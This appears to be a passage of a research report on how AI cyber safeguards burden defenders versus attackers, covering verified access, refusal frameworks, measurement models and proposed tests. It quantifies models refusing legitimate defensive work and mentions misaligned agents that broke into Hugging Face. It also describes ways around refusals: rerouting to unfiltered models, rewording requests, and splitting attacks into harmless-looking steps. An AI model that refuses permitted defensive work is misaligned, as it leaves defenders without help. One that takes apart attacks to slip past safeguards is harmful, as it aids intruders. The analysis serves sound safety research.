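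Users report mixed experiences with verification. WWT, which advises companies on security and so has an interest in the subject, writes that some applicants were approved within a business day. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher reports that Anthropic verified him instantly, while OpenAI kept rejecting him as an individual after a successful ID check. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user reports losing access when a paid plan lapsed and being unable to get it back after paying again. People with problems are more likely to post, so these accounts don't show how often verification fails. OpenAI acknowledges that an error of its own led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts and ask the owners to reapply.

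The clearest gap in verified access is for responders who need it the same night. If Hugging Face had applied on 13 July, the day of the attacker's last action, an answer would have been due on 15 July under Anthropic's current two-day target, a day before Hugging Face published its first disclosure. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still listed a target of seven business days in early October, which would have made the answer due on 22 July. Only an administrator or owner can apply for an organisation, and access to Mythos takes about five more business days on some cloud platforms. WWT's advice to get verified before an incident is sensible, but a council or clinic that has never had a serious intrusion may not know that it needs to.

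Many such organisations would call in an outside firm, which faces further checks. Anthropic's approval at first covers only a firm's own systems, and work for clients needs a second application that takes about a week. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation can join the Red Team tier if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and evidence of recent work. These conditions exclude both criminals' newly registered shell companies and honest firms in their first year.

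Individuals have fewer options. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan and a physical security key, excludes anyone under 18 and does not offer Daybreak in every region. Its support staff cannot overturn a rejection. A student who wants to practise penetration testing cannot join either company's higher tier as an individual. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, although some of those customers investigate cybercrime.

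Both companies offer help to defenders who have little money. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) announced free, regular scans for open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Cheaper access doesn't help someone who fails the identity check.

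### Giving users the results without the model

Providers can also run the model themselves and share only the results, such as suggested patches or security alerts. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the most risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A user who receives only the results has much less ability to steer it.

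With Claude Security, a company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan selects its own code, Mythos scans it, and the company gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested fixes. Pogorelec reports that customers can use Mythos 5.2 through this product without joining the verification programme. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws.

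The best evidence that Mythos helps defenders is the number of flaws Glasswing partners have found with it. *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, puts the total at 129,000 or more verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Those partners had access to the model itself, so the figure doesn't show how well a product with fixed outputs would work. Finding flaws is also only part of defenders' work, and Anthropic writes that the project hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

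This remedy avoids misjudged tasks by fixing the task in advance. It suits routine scanning, which can run unattended until a person has to approve a patch, much better than an investigation, in which a responder needs to ask new questions as she learns what the intruder did. Security companies could build tools for investigations too, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists incident response among the services that approved partners can offer. The customer would then depend on the partner's prices and availability during an attack.

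### Judging what an answer would contribute

Verifying some users does not change the refusal rules for everyone else. Irregular wants to change those rules by having models judge the technical content of a request instead of its topic or the user's stated purpose. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* applies this approach to the cloud-storage request described earlier, which models refused or answered depending on how it was introduced.

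The table compares Irregular's ratings of that request with plausible ratings for the engineer's request to list an intruder's commands from a log.

| Property | Find passwords and delete logs | List an intruder's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | Meaningful | Low |
| Harm if the user is an attacker | Moderate | Low |
| Technical complexity | Low to moderate | Low |
| Benefit for defence | Limited | High |
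| Frequency among legitimate users | Low | High |

One of Irregular's sample policies allows a request only if the possible harm is low and the benefit for defence is at least moderate. The first request fails both conditions however the user introduces it, while the second passes. The log's contents needn't change this result, because the ratings depend on what an answer would help someone do. A classifier that reacted to the commands in the file would miss the difference between the two requests.

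The strict policy would still stop some valuable work. If the engineer asked the model to decode a malicious program, a rater might call the possible harm moderate, since the decoded program could be reused. Under the policy, the model would then have to refuse, even if the answer would help her a great deal. Irregular accepts that such a policy would block many legitimate requests and offers a more complex one that weighs all five properties.

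The framework makes decisions more consistent but cannot establish whether a user has permission, so a tester whose client has agreed to the password search would get the same refusal as a thief. WWT instead proposes that providers treat a request to analyse exploit payloads and control-channel traces as a sign of defensive work. This rule would have helped Hugging Face, but attackers could learn to present their requests as investigations.

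Irregular describes its ratings as expert judgement rather than measurement, so it is unclear how many wrong refusals they would prevent. For an unattended agent, an automatic classifier would have to assign the ratings, and nobody would be there to challenge a bad one. The framework also rates each prompt in isolation, so it can miss an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking steps, as the attacker did in the case known as GTG-1002. It also ignores earlier steps that could show that an agent's task is an investigation.

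### Safeguards under the security team's control

Cisco Talos argues that each organisation's security team should decide what its AI may do, so that a provider's change of policy can't stop an investigation. It does not want to abolish safeguards. It proposes four arrangements and admits that each has a drawback.

A team can run a model on its own hardware, if it can afford the chips and find the specialists, or rent machines from a company that adds no filters. Talos warns that dedicated machines are often in short supply, and that a shared service may bring back both the filters and concerns about who sees the data.

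The third arrangement keeps a hosted model for most work. A program called a gateway detects refusals and sends those requests to a smaller model that the team controls. The team must then maintain two systems, and the second model may interpret a request differently from the first.

The fourth remedy is the most speculative. Companies in one industry would jointly pay for an unrestricted model, much as they already share information about threats. They would have to agree on rules for using it, and during an attack on the whole industry, every member would need the same machines at once.

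Rerouting looks best suited to an unattended agent, but it works only if the gateway notices the refusal, so Talos overstates when it writes that rerouting guarantees a response. A classifier's block may carry a label, but a refusal that the model was trained to give is ordinary text. In the competition study, 35 of the 100 answers that a list of typical refusal phrases flagged were not refusals. If each step of a 100-step investigation had an independent 1% chance of a refusal, about 63% of investigations would meet at least one. If the gateway recognised 95% of refusals, about 5% of investigations would still contain at least one that it missed.

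Rerouting also sends the most hostile files to the smaller model, which may be easier to manipulate with planted instructions, so the team still needs an injection detector. None of the four arrangements makes that detector less likely to flag harmless content, though the team can choose the detector and set its threshold. Better detectors, or the simple changes to their inputs described earlier, address false alarms more directly.

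The main evidence for self-hosting is the Hugging Face investigation, which succeeded at a company that already had the skills. Talos reports no trial of rerouting or a shared model. Its parent company, Cisco, sells security products and data-centre equipment, so it could profit if more companies built their own AI systems. Cisco is also a partner in OpenAI's access programme, so it has an interest in hosted models too.

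### The risks of fewer restrictions

Providers have reasons not to give every defender an unrestricted model. An approved applicant may misuse the access, and OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Someone else may also steal the access, and this risk is greatest during an incident, because the intruder may already be collecting passwords and keys from the network where the defender's agent runs. An intruder who found a long-lived key could use a powerful model in the victim's name. The rules on security keys and short-lived credentials make access harder to get, but they also limit this risk.

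The value of stolen access to a model depends on how much more capable it is than the models anyone can download. Stolen access to Mythos could be valuable to an ambitious attacker. Criminals who broke into a hospital running GLM-5.3 on its own machines would gain little from the model itself, because they could already download it, although they might take over the hospital's agent.

The agent itself can also do damage. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment as risks of reduced safeguards, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with fewer restrictions. OpenAI advises approved users to isolate their agents from important systems and strongly encourages them to turn on automatic review of risky actions. This review could also stop an unattended agent from doing legitimate work, but it is based on what the agent is about to do rather than on alarming text the agent has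 read.

Providers can narrow the safety margin for everyone instead of making exceptions for more people. Anthropic's falling block counts suggest it has begun to do this. A narrower margin can reduce both kinds of error. It also helps agents that are already running, and users don't have to apply for it. It cannot help when a security tester and an attacker send exactly the same request, so the riskiest work would still require verification.

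The security company CrowdStrike proposes in *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* that defenders treat the blocks that remain as hints that something in their code deserves a closer look. An unattended agent could record these hints for a person to check in the morning. The hints may be weak, since classifiers have also interrupted plenty of ordinary coding. The original task would still be unfinished.

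## How the asymmetry could be measured

Verified access and the other remedies should reduce the burden of refusals on defenders, but nobody has compared that burden with the one on attackers. Comparing refusal rates alone is not enough, because safeguards are meant to block attackers more often.

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran AI agents on attack and defence tasks in the same software. The attack tasks were 39 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark. For defence, the agents searched a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each agent tried every task three times. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attack runs, but only 5 of the 93 defence runs contained a refusal.

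The asymmetry depends on how much each side loses after a refusal, which those rates don't measure. By the rates alone, attackers carry nearly the whole burden, but anyone refused by Fable 5 could have taken the same exercises to DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that refused none of them and solved 86.4%. A defender refused in the middle of an intrusion might lose a night's work.

### What each side loses per task

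Someone who stays with a hosted model loses time only when it blocks a task. If *r* is the chance of a block and *c* is the time the fastest way to recover takes, the average time lost per task is *r* × *c*. Recovery might mean rewording the request, accepting a fallback model's answer, doing the job by hand or, for an attacker, finding a bypass.

Someone who switches to an open-weight model pays a one-off cost *F* for setup, vetting and approval, spread over *N* tasks. The replacement may also be less capable, which costs *g* on every task. The average loss is then *F*/*N* + *g*. Each person takes the cheaper option, so the burden per task is:

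min(*r* × *c*, *F*/*N* + *g*)

All the burdens have to be measured in the same unit, such as minutes. If both options are a greater burden than the task is worth, the person gives up and loses the value of the task instead.

The closest precedent comes from research on people who adapt to automated decisions. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines a person's burden as the least money or effort she needs to get a classifier to accept her. It averages this burden over the people in each group who deserve acceptance, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, and calls the difference between two groups' averages the social gap. The same calculation works for defenders and attackers, but attackers do not deserve acceptance, so the gap between the two groups is not an injustice in that sense.

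In an invented example, the hosted model blocks 10% of a defender's tasks and 90% of an attacker's, and each block adds an hour of work. If both stay with that model, the defender loses an average of 6 minutes per task and the attacker loses 54. Switching to a weaker model takes the defender 40 hours, mostly for approvals, and the attacker 16. The weaker model also adds 3 minutes to each task. Over 200 tasks each, the defender would therefore lose an average of 15 minutes per task by switching, and the attacker 7.8.

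The defender stays and loses 6 minutes, while the attacker switches and loses 7.8 minutes. The attacker's refusal rate is nine times the defender's, but the attacker's burden is only 1.3 times the defender's.

### When defenders bear more

The next table changes *g*, *N* and the defender's switching cost. All figures are minutes per task.

| Situation | Defender stays | Defender switches | Attacker stays | Attacker switches | Heavier burden |
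|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 15 | 54 | 7.8 | Attacker, by 1.8 |
| Open-weight model equally good (*g* = 0) | 6 | 12 | 54 | 4.8 | Defender, by 1.2 |
| Open-weight model much worse (*g* = 20) | 6 | 32 | 54 | 24.8 | Attacker, by 18.8 |
| Few tasks (*N* = 20) | 6 | 123 | 54 | 51 | Attacker, by 45 |
| Many tasks (*N* = 1,000) | 6 | 5.4 | 54 | 4.0 | Defender, by 1.4 |
| Many tasks, and the defender switches as cheaply as the attacker | 6 | 4.0 | 54 | 4.0 | Neither |

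In this example, a large capability gap protects defenders because they can stay with the hosted model and accept an occasional block. Attackers with many tasks can spread the setup burden across them, so it hardly matters. At the starting value of *g*, switching becomes worthwhile for the attacker after 19 tasks, but for the defender only after 800.

If both sides lose the same capability and refusals hinder attackers more, defenders can bear the heavier overall burden only if switching to an alternative takes them more time or money per task. The argument that refusals favour attackers then depends on how much procurement rules, privacy reviews and a shortage of specialists hold defenders back when they switch, not on the refusal rate.

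The other way defenders can come out worse is if blocked tasks take a long time to do by hand. If a model blocks 60% of the tasks in a real intrusion and each blocked task takes ten hours by hand, staying with that model adds an average of six hours per task. The defender would rather switch models, but the 40 hours of approvals this requires cannot be completed that night.

A gateway that sends only refused tasks to a second model changes the result again. The user loses capability only on those tasks, so the average burden per task is *F*/*N* + *r* × *g*. With 1,000 tasks, the attacker now bears more, at about 3.7 minutes per task compared with 2.7 for the defender. This leaves out the work of maintaining two systems.

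### A rough value for lost capability

Kassianik and colleagues' scores allow a first estimate of *g*. The table compares three open-weight models with the best hosted model on each side.

| Model | Attack exercises solved | Defence points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Best hosted model | 94.1% (GPT-5.5) | 93.9% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.5% | 68.2% |

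If each lost percentage point means someone must redo another 1% of tasks by hand, at an hour each, switching to Kimi K3 adds 4.7 minutes per task for an attacker and 4.1 for a defender. Switching to DeepSeek V4 Flash adds 4.6 minutes for the attacker but 12.5 for the defender. The choice of replacement can therefore create an asymmetry even if switching takes no time. A defender may not be able to choose Kimi K3, however. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for running it.

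These are weak estimates. The defence questions come from a public dataset released in 2017, and Claude Opus 4.8 earned half the points without seeing any logs. Kassianik and colleagues report this check only for hosted models, so it is unclear whether prior knowledge makes the gap look too large or too small. The table may also understate how much attackers lose, because Fable 5 refused every exercise and its score therefore doesn't measure how much it could have helped them.

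### Attacks prevented and defence lost

Refusals can burden defenders more than attackers on each task and still be worthwhile. Suppose a safeguard delays defenders by 6 minutes on each of 100,000 tasks, or 10,000 hours in total, while most attackers lose less time because they switch to another model. If the safeguard also stops one attack that would have taken hospitals 20,000 hours to recover from, it saves more time than defenders lose.

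Average burdens are a poor measure of the attacks a safeguard prevents. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* adds up the defensive value of answers across all users but assesses offensive value one answer at a time, because a small fraction of attacks causes most of the harm. A safeguard could barely hinder the average attacker and still be valuable because it stops one capable group.

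*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI-enabled attacks separately for each tier of attacker, by multiplying the number of additional attempts by their success rate and the harm per success. Its estimate for a model at the level of GPT-5.5 is about $55.9 billion. Refusals would prevent only the harm from attackers who neither switch models nor find a way around the refusals, and nobody knows how much that is.

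Commey studies the related choice of whether to withhold a model or release its weights. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders each find a substitute for a withheld model after a random delay, so withholding gives attackers an advantage in access if they tend to find one sooner. That advantage alone doesn't settle whether to release the weights. In one example, attackers take half a year on average and defenders take two years. After one year, about 86% of attackers and 39% of defenders have a substitute, so release would give access to more new defenders than new attackers. But release would still add slightly more capability on the attackers' side if the model were five times as useful to attackers as to defenders.

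Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of cases when the inputs vary over narrow ranges and in 32.3% when they vary over wide ones. These percentages, which are not probabilities, show how much the answer depends on inputs that nobody has measured, including how often providers block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception.

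### What fairness research offers

Researchers who study lending and criminal justice have long compared classifiers' errors between groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) argues against requiring equal overall acceptance rates, because even a perfect classifier would accept two groups at different rates if they repaid loans at different rates. The paper proposes two other criteria. Equal opportunity requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of acceptance in both groups, while equalized odds also requires equal acceptance rates among people who would not repay.

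For cyber safeguards, being a defender corresponds to repaying the loan, so equal opportunity can compare groups of defenders with each other but not defenders with attackers. For example, a hospital's incident responders and a software company's programmers should have the same chance of getting a legitimate request answered.

If a classifier has the same error rates for two kinds of work, its blocks are less reliable in the kind where malicious requests are rarer. Suppose 10% of malware requests and 1% of log requests are malicious, and the classifier catches 80% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones in both groups. About 64% of the malware requests it blocked would be malicious, compared with only 14% of the log requests it blocked. To make blocks equally reliable in both groups, the provider would have to accept different error rates.

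*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) describes this as an impossibility result. Equal error rates and equally reliable predictions cannot both hold unless the groups have equal base rates or the classifier separates the classes perfectly. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves related conflicts for risk scores. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false-positive rates are not a good measure of fairness. A higher false-positive rate for malware analysts therefore does not by itself prove that a provider treats them unfairly, although they still lose time to the false positives.

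Equal rates can also hide unequal burdens. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) shows that equalising how often a classifier selects people from each group may not equalise the burden of getting selected. Milli and colleagues prove that if adapting is harder for one group, making a classifier stricter to resist manipulation never narrows the gap in burden between the groups' deserving members, and usually widens it. This result applies directly to safety margins, so a wider margin would probably hurt a small clinic more than a security firm with its own models, even if both send the same requests.

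*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) finds that when one group can adapt to a classifier more easily than another, the classifier errs by accepting members of the first group and rejecting members of the second. Attackers who practise getting past a safeguard may have this advantage over an administrator who first encounters a refusal during an incident.

Hardt and colleagues also note that all such measures are limited because very different causes can produce the same pattern of decisions. Researchers therefore cannot tell from error rates why a classifier blocked a request, and need an experiment to find the cause.

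### Varying the task and the tool output

A factorial test would try every combination of task and tool output. The task would be to investigate an intrusion, to do something neutral such as counting the lines in a file, or to do something harmful such as preparing an attack on another company. The tool output would be a real attack artefact, the same artefact with its dangerous parts redacted, or a harmless log. Liu's replay method could supply the harmless logs.

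The refusal rates below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Task | Harmless log | Redacted artefact | Real artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 2% | 4% | 14% |
| Neutral | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Harmful | 95% | 96% | 98% |

In this example, the dangerous text raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points for investigations and 8 for neutral tasks. The tool output therefore causes most of the false alarms, and rewording the request would help little. If refusals were high only in the investigation row, and equally high in all three columns, the wording of the request would be the more likely cause. A good safeguard would produce a much higher refusal rate in the harmful row than in the other two, with almost no difference between columns.

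The harmful row identifies models that answer everything. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, likewise wants developers to test safeguards for both false refusals and bypasses. Siddik also points out that attackers and responders could submit the same artefact but make different requests in practice. The test can therefore show causes, but estimating *r* for each side requires knowing the mix of tasks that side submits.

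*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) already uses a similar design. It varies whether the target of a security test is a dummy or a real website, and separately whether the target's address looks local or public. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every exercise in which a dummy had a public-looking address, so the public-looking address alone was enough to stop legitimate practice. The paper measures an agent's usefulness as its success rate multiplied by the share of tasks it doesn't refuse. This treats each refusal as a total loss, whereas a measure of burden would also count what the user recovers afterwards.

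The factorial test also has weaknesses. Redacting a log to make it less alarming can also make it shorter or harder to read. A model may recognise a famous malware sample. The harmful requests could lead the provider to suspend the test account or apply extra checks to it, which would affect the other rows. The testers would need the provider's permission and a separate account for each row. They should record which safeguard stopped the task.

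### How many tasks a test needs

Refusals are rare enough that small tests often cannot detect a difference. Suppose the true rates are 12% and 6%, close to the overall rate and Llama's rate in Campbell and colleagues' competition data. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.12 − 0.06)² ≈ 350

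Comparing any two cells of the factorial test at these rates would take about 350 tasks per cell, or 3,150 for all nine. Distinguishing a 12% rate from a 9% rate would take more than 1,600 tasks per group.

The formula assumes independent tasks. Running one task five times gives less information than running five different tasks, because a model that refuses a task once will often refuse it again. If the correlation between repeated runs is 0.5, each group needs three times as many runs, or about 1,050 (210 different tasks run five times each).

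The 93 defence runs in Kassianik and colleagues' study came from only 31 questions. Even if all 93 were independent, Fable 5's 5 refusals would be consistent with a true refusal rate from about 2% to 12%.

### Measuring whole tasks

Testers can get *r* from refusal rates, but to measure *c* and *g* they have to follow tasks to the end. They could give the same investigation to an agent with normal safeguards, one with fallback, one with the safeguards off and one running an open-weight model. They would record whether each finished correctly, how long it took and what it cost. Only a provider can supply the version with the safeguards off.

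The results depend on what the test software does after a refusal. Kassianik and colleagues' agents stop at the first refusal detected in a run, which makes refusals easy to count but leaves little chance to observe recovery. A better test would let the agent or a person try the usual workarounds and keep timing until the task is done. Commey suggests matched trials of incident response, in which different teams handle the same incident under different access conditions. These would be more realistic but expensive, and the teams' skills would differ.

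Comparing results before and after a change in access is easier but less reliable. After Kassianik and colleagues' account passed an OpenAI identity check, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the attack exercises rose from 9.4% to 87.2%. But all three GPT-5.6 models' scores fell by 12 to 14 percentage points on the defence questions, which had drawn no refusals before the check. Identity checks are unlikely to make a model worse at reading logs, so something else probably also changed between the runs. Kassianik and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to verification alone.

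### Evidence from working defenders

Security teams could keep refusal logs. For each blocked task, they would note what the agent was reading, which workaround they used and when they finished. They would also have to record tasks that were not blocked. The logs would miss tasks that nobody attempted because the team had learned to expect a refusal. Teams could find some of these by asking staff, on randomly chosen days, what they had avoided giving to the AI.

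A provider could measure the effect of its safety margin by varying a classifier's threshold at random. Some verified organisations would get the current threshold and others a slightly higher one, which blocks less. Because assignment is random, a difference in completed work would come from the threshold rather than the kind of customer. The provider should assign whole organisations rather than individual users, since colleagues share accounts and advice. With 20 tasks from each organisation and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same organisation, distinguishing a 12% rate from a 6% rate would take just over 50 organisations per group.

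This trial would show only the effect of small changes near the current threshold. Including unverified users would make the trial more representative but riskier, because attackers could open several accounts and keep the one that is blocked least.

An audit avoids that risk. Independent reviewers would judge whether requests from verified defenders were for legitimate work. They would see a random sample of blocked requests mixed with unblocked ones, without knowing which were which. Verified users often have looser safeguards than the public, so their blocks would understate the general rate. The provider could correct for this by running the standard classifier on their requests and only recording what it would have blocked. Even then, verified defenders may not resemble those who never applied for verification. The sampled requests may also contain stolen data, so the reviewers might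 have to work within the provider's or customer's organization.

### Evidence on attackers

Enforcement records are the obvious source of data on attackers. For accounts it bans, a provider could count how many requests it refused, how many attempts each bypass took and how many of their owners returned under another name. These counts would give rough values of *r* and *c* for attackers who were caught, who are probably less skilled than those who weren't. They wouldn't help estimate *F* or *g*, because providers can't observe attackers after they leave.

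Counting attacks does not reliably show how much refusals hinder attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's effect on the frequency of attacks is still unknown, and that a recorded increase could come from better detection. A fall in recorded attacks after a provider tightened its safeguards would be just as hard to interpret.

Providers could instead pay professional testers to attack a simulated company, giving some a hosted model with its normal safeguards and others an open-weight model they must set up themselves. Recording the hours each group needs would measure all the attackers' quantities in the same units as the defenders'. Professional testers don't fear arrest, and they are more skilled than many criminals, so providers should include beginners too.

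### What providers would have to publish

Providers hold most of the missing numbers for hosted models.

| Quantity | Figures to publish |
|---|---|
| Defenders' chance of a block (*r*) | Share of verified defenders' tasks that standard safeguards would block, by type of work, by safeguard, and by whether the request or a tool output triggered the block |
| Attackers' chance of a block (*r*) | Share of cyber requests refused on accounts later banned for attacks |
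| Cost of recovery (*c*) | Time from a block to a completed task, including the slowest tenth, and the share of blocked tasks that users abandon |
| Cost of getting verified | Applications, approvals, rejections and waiting times, by size of organisation |
| Number of tasks (*N*) | Cyber tasks per organisation, including how unevenly they are spread |
| Lost capability (*g*) | Scores with safeguards on, with safeguards off and with the fallback model, on both investigations and attacks |

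Each figure needs a date, a definition of a block, and the number of tasks it is based on. Commey also proposes that providers report how many customers move to substitute services, which would show how often users find staying more burdensome than switching.

Some of the figures could help attackers. For instance, a breakdown of which artefacts trigger a classifier would show malware authors what to plant in their code. Providers could give such details to a government institute or an independent auditor and publish only the totals. Figures for the cost of switching to an open-weight model would still have to come from organisations that have switched.
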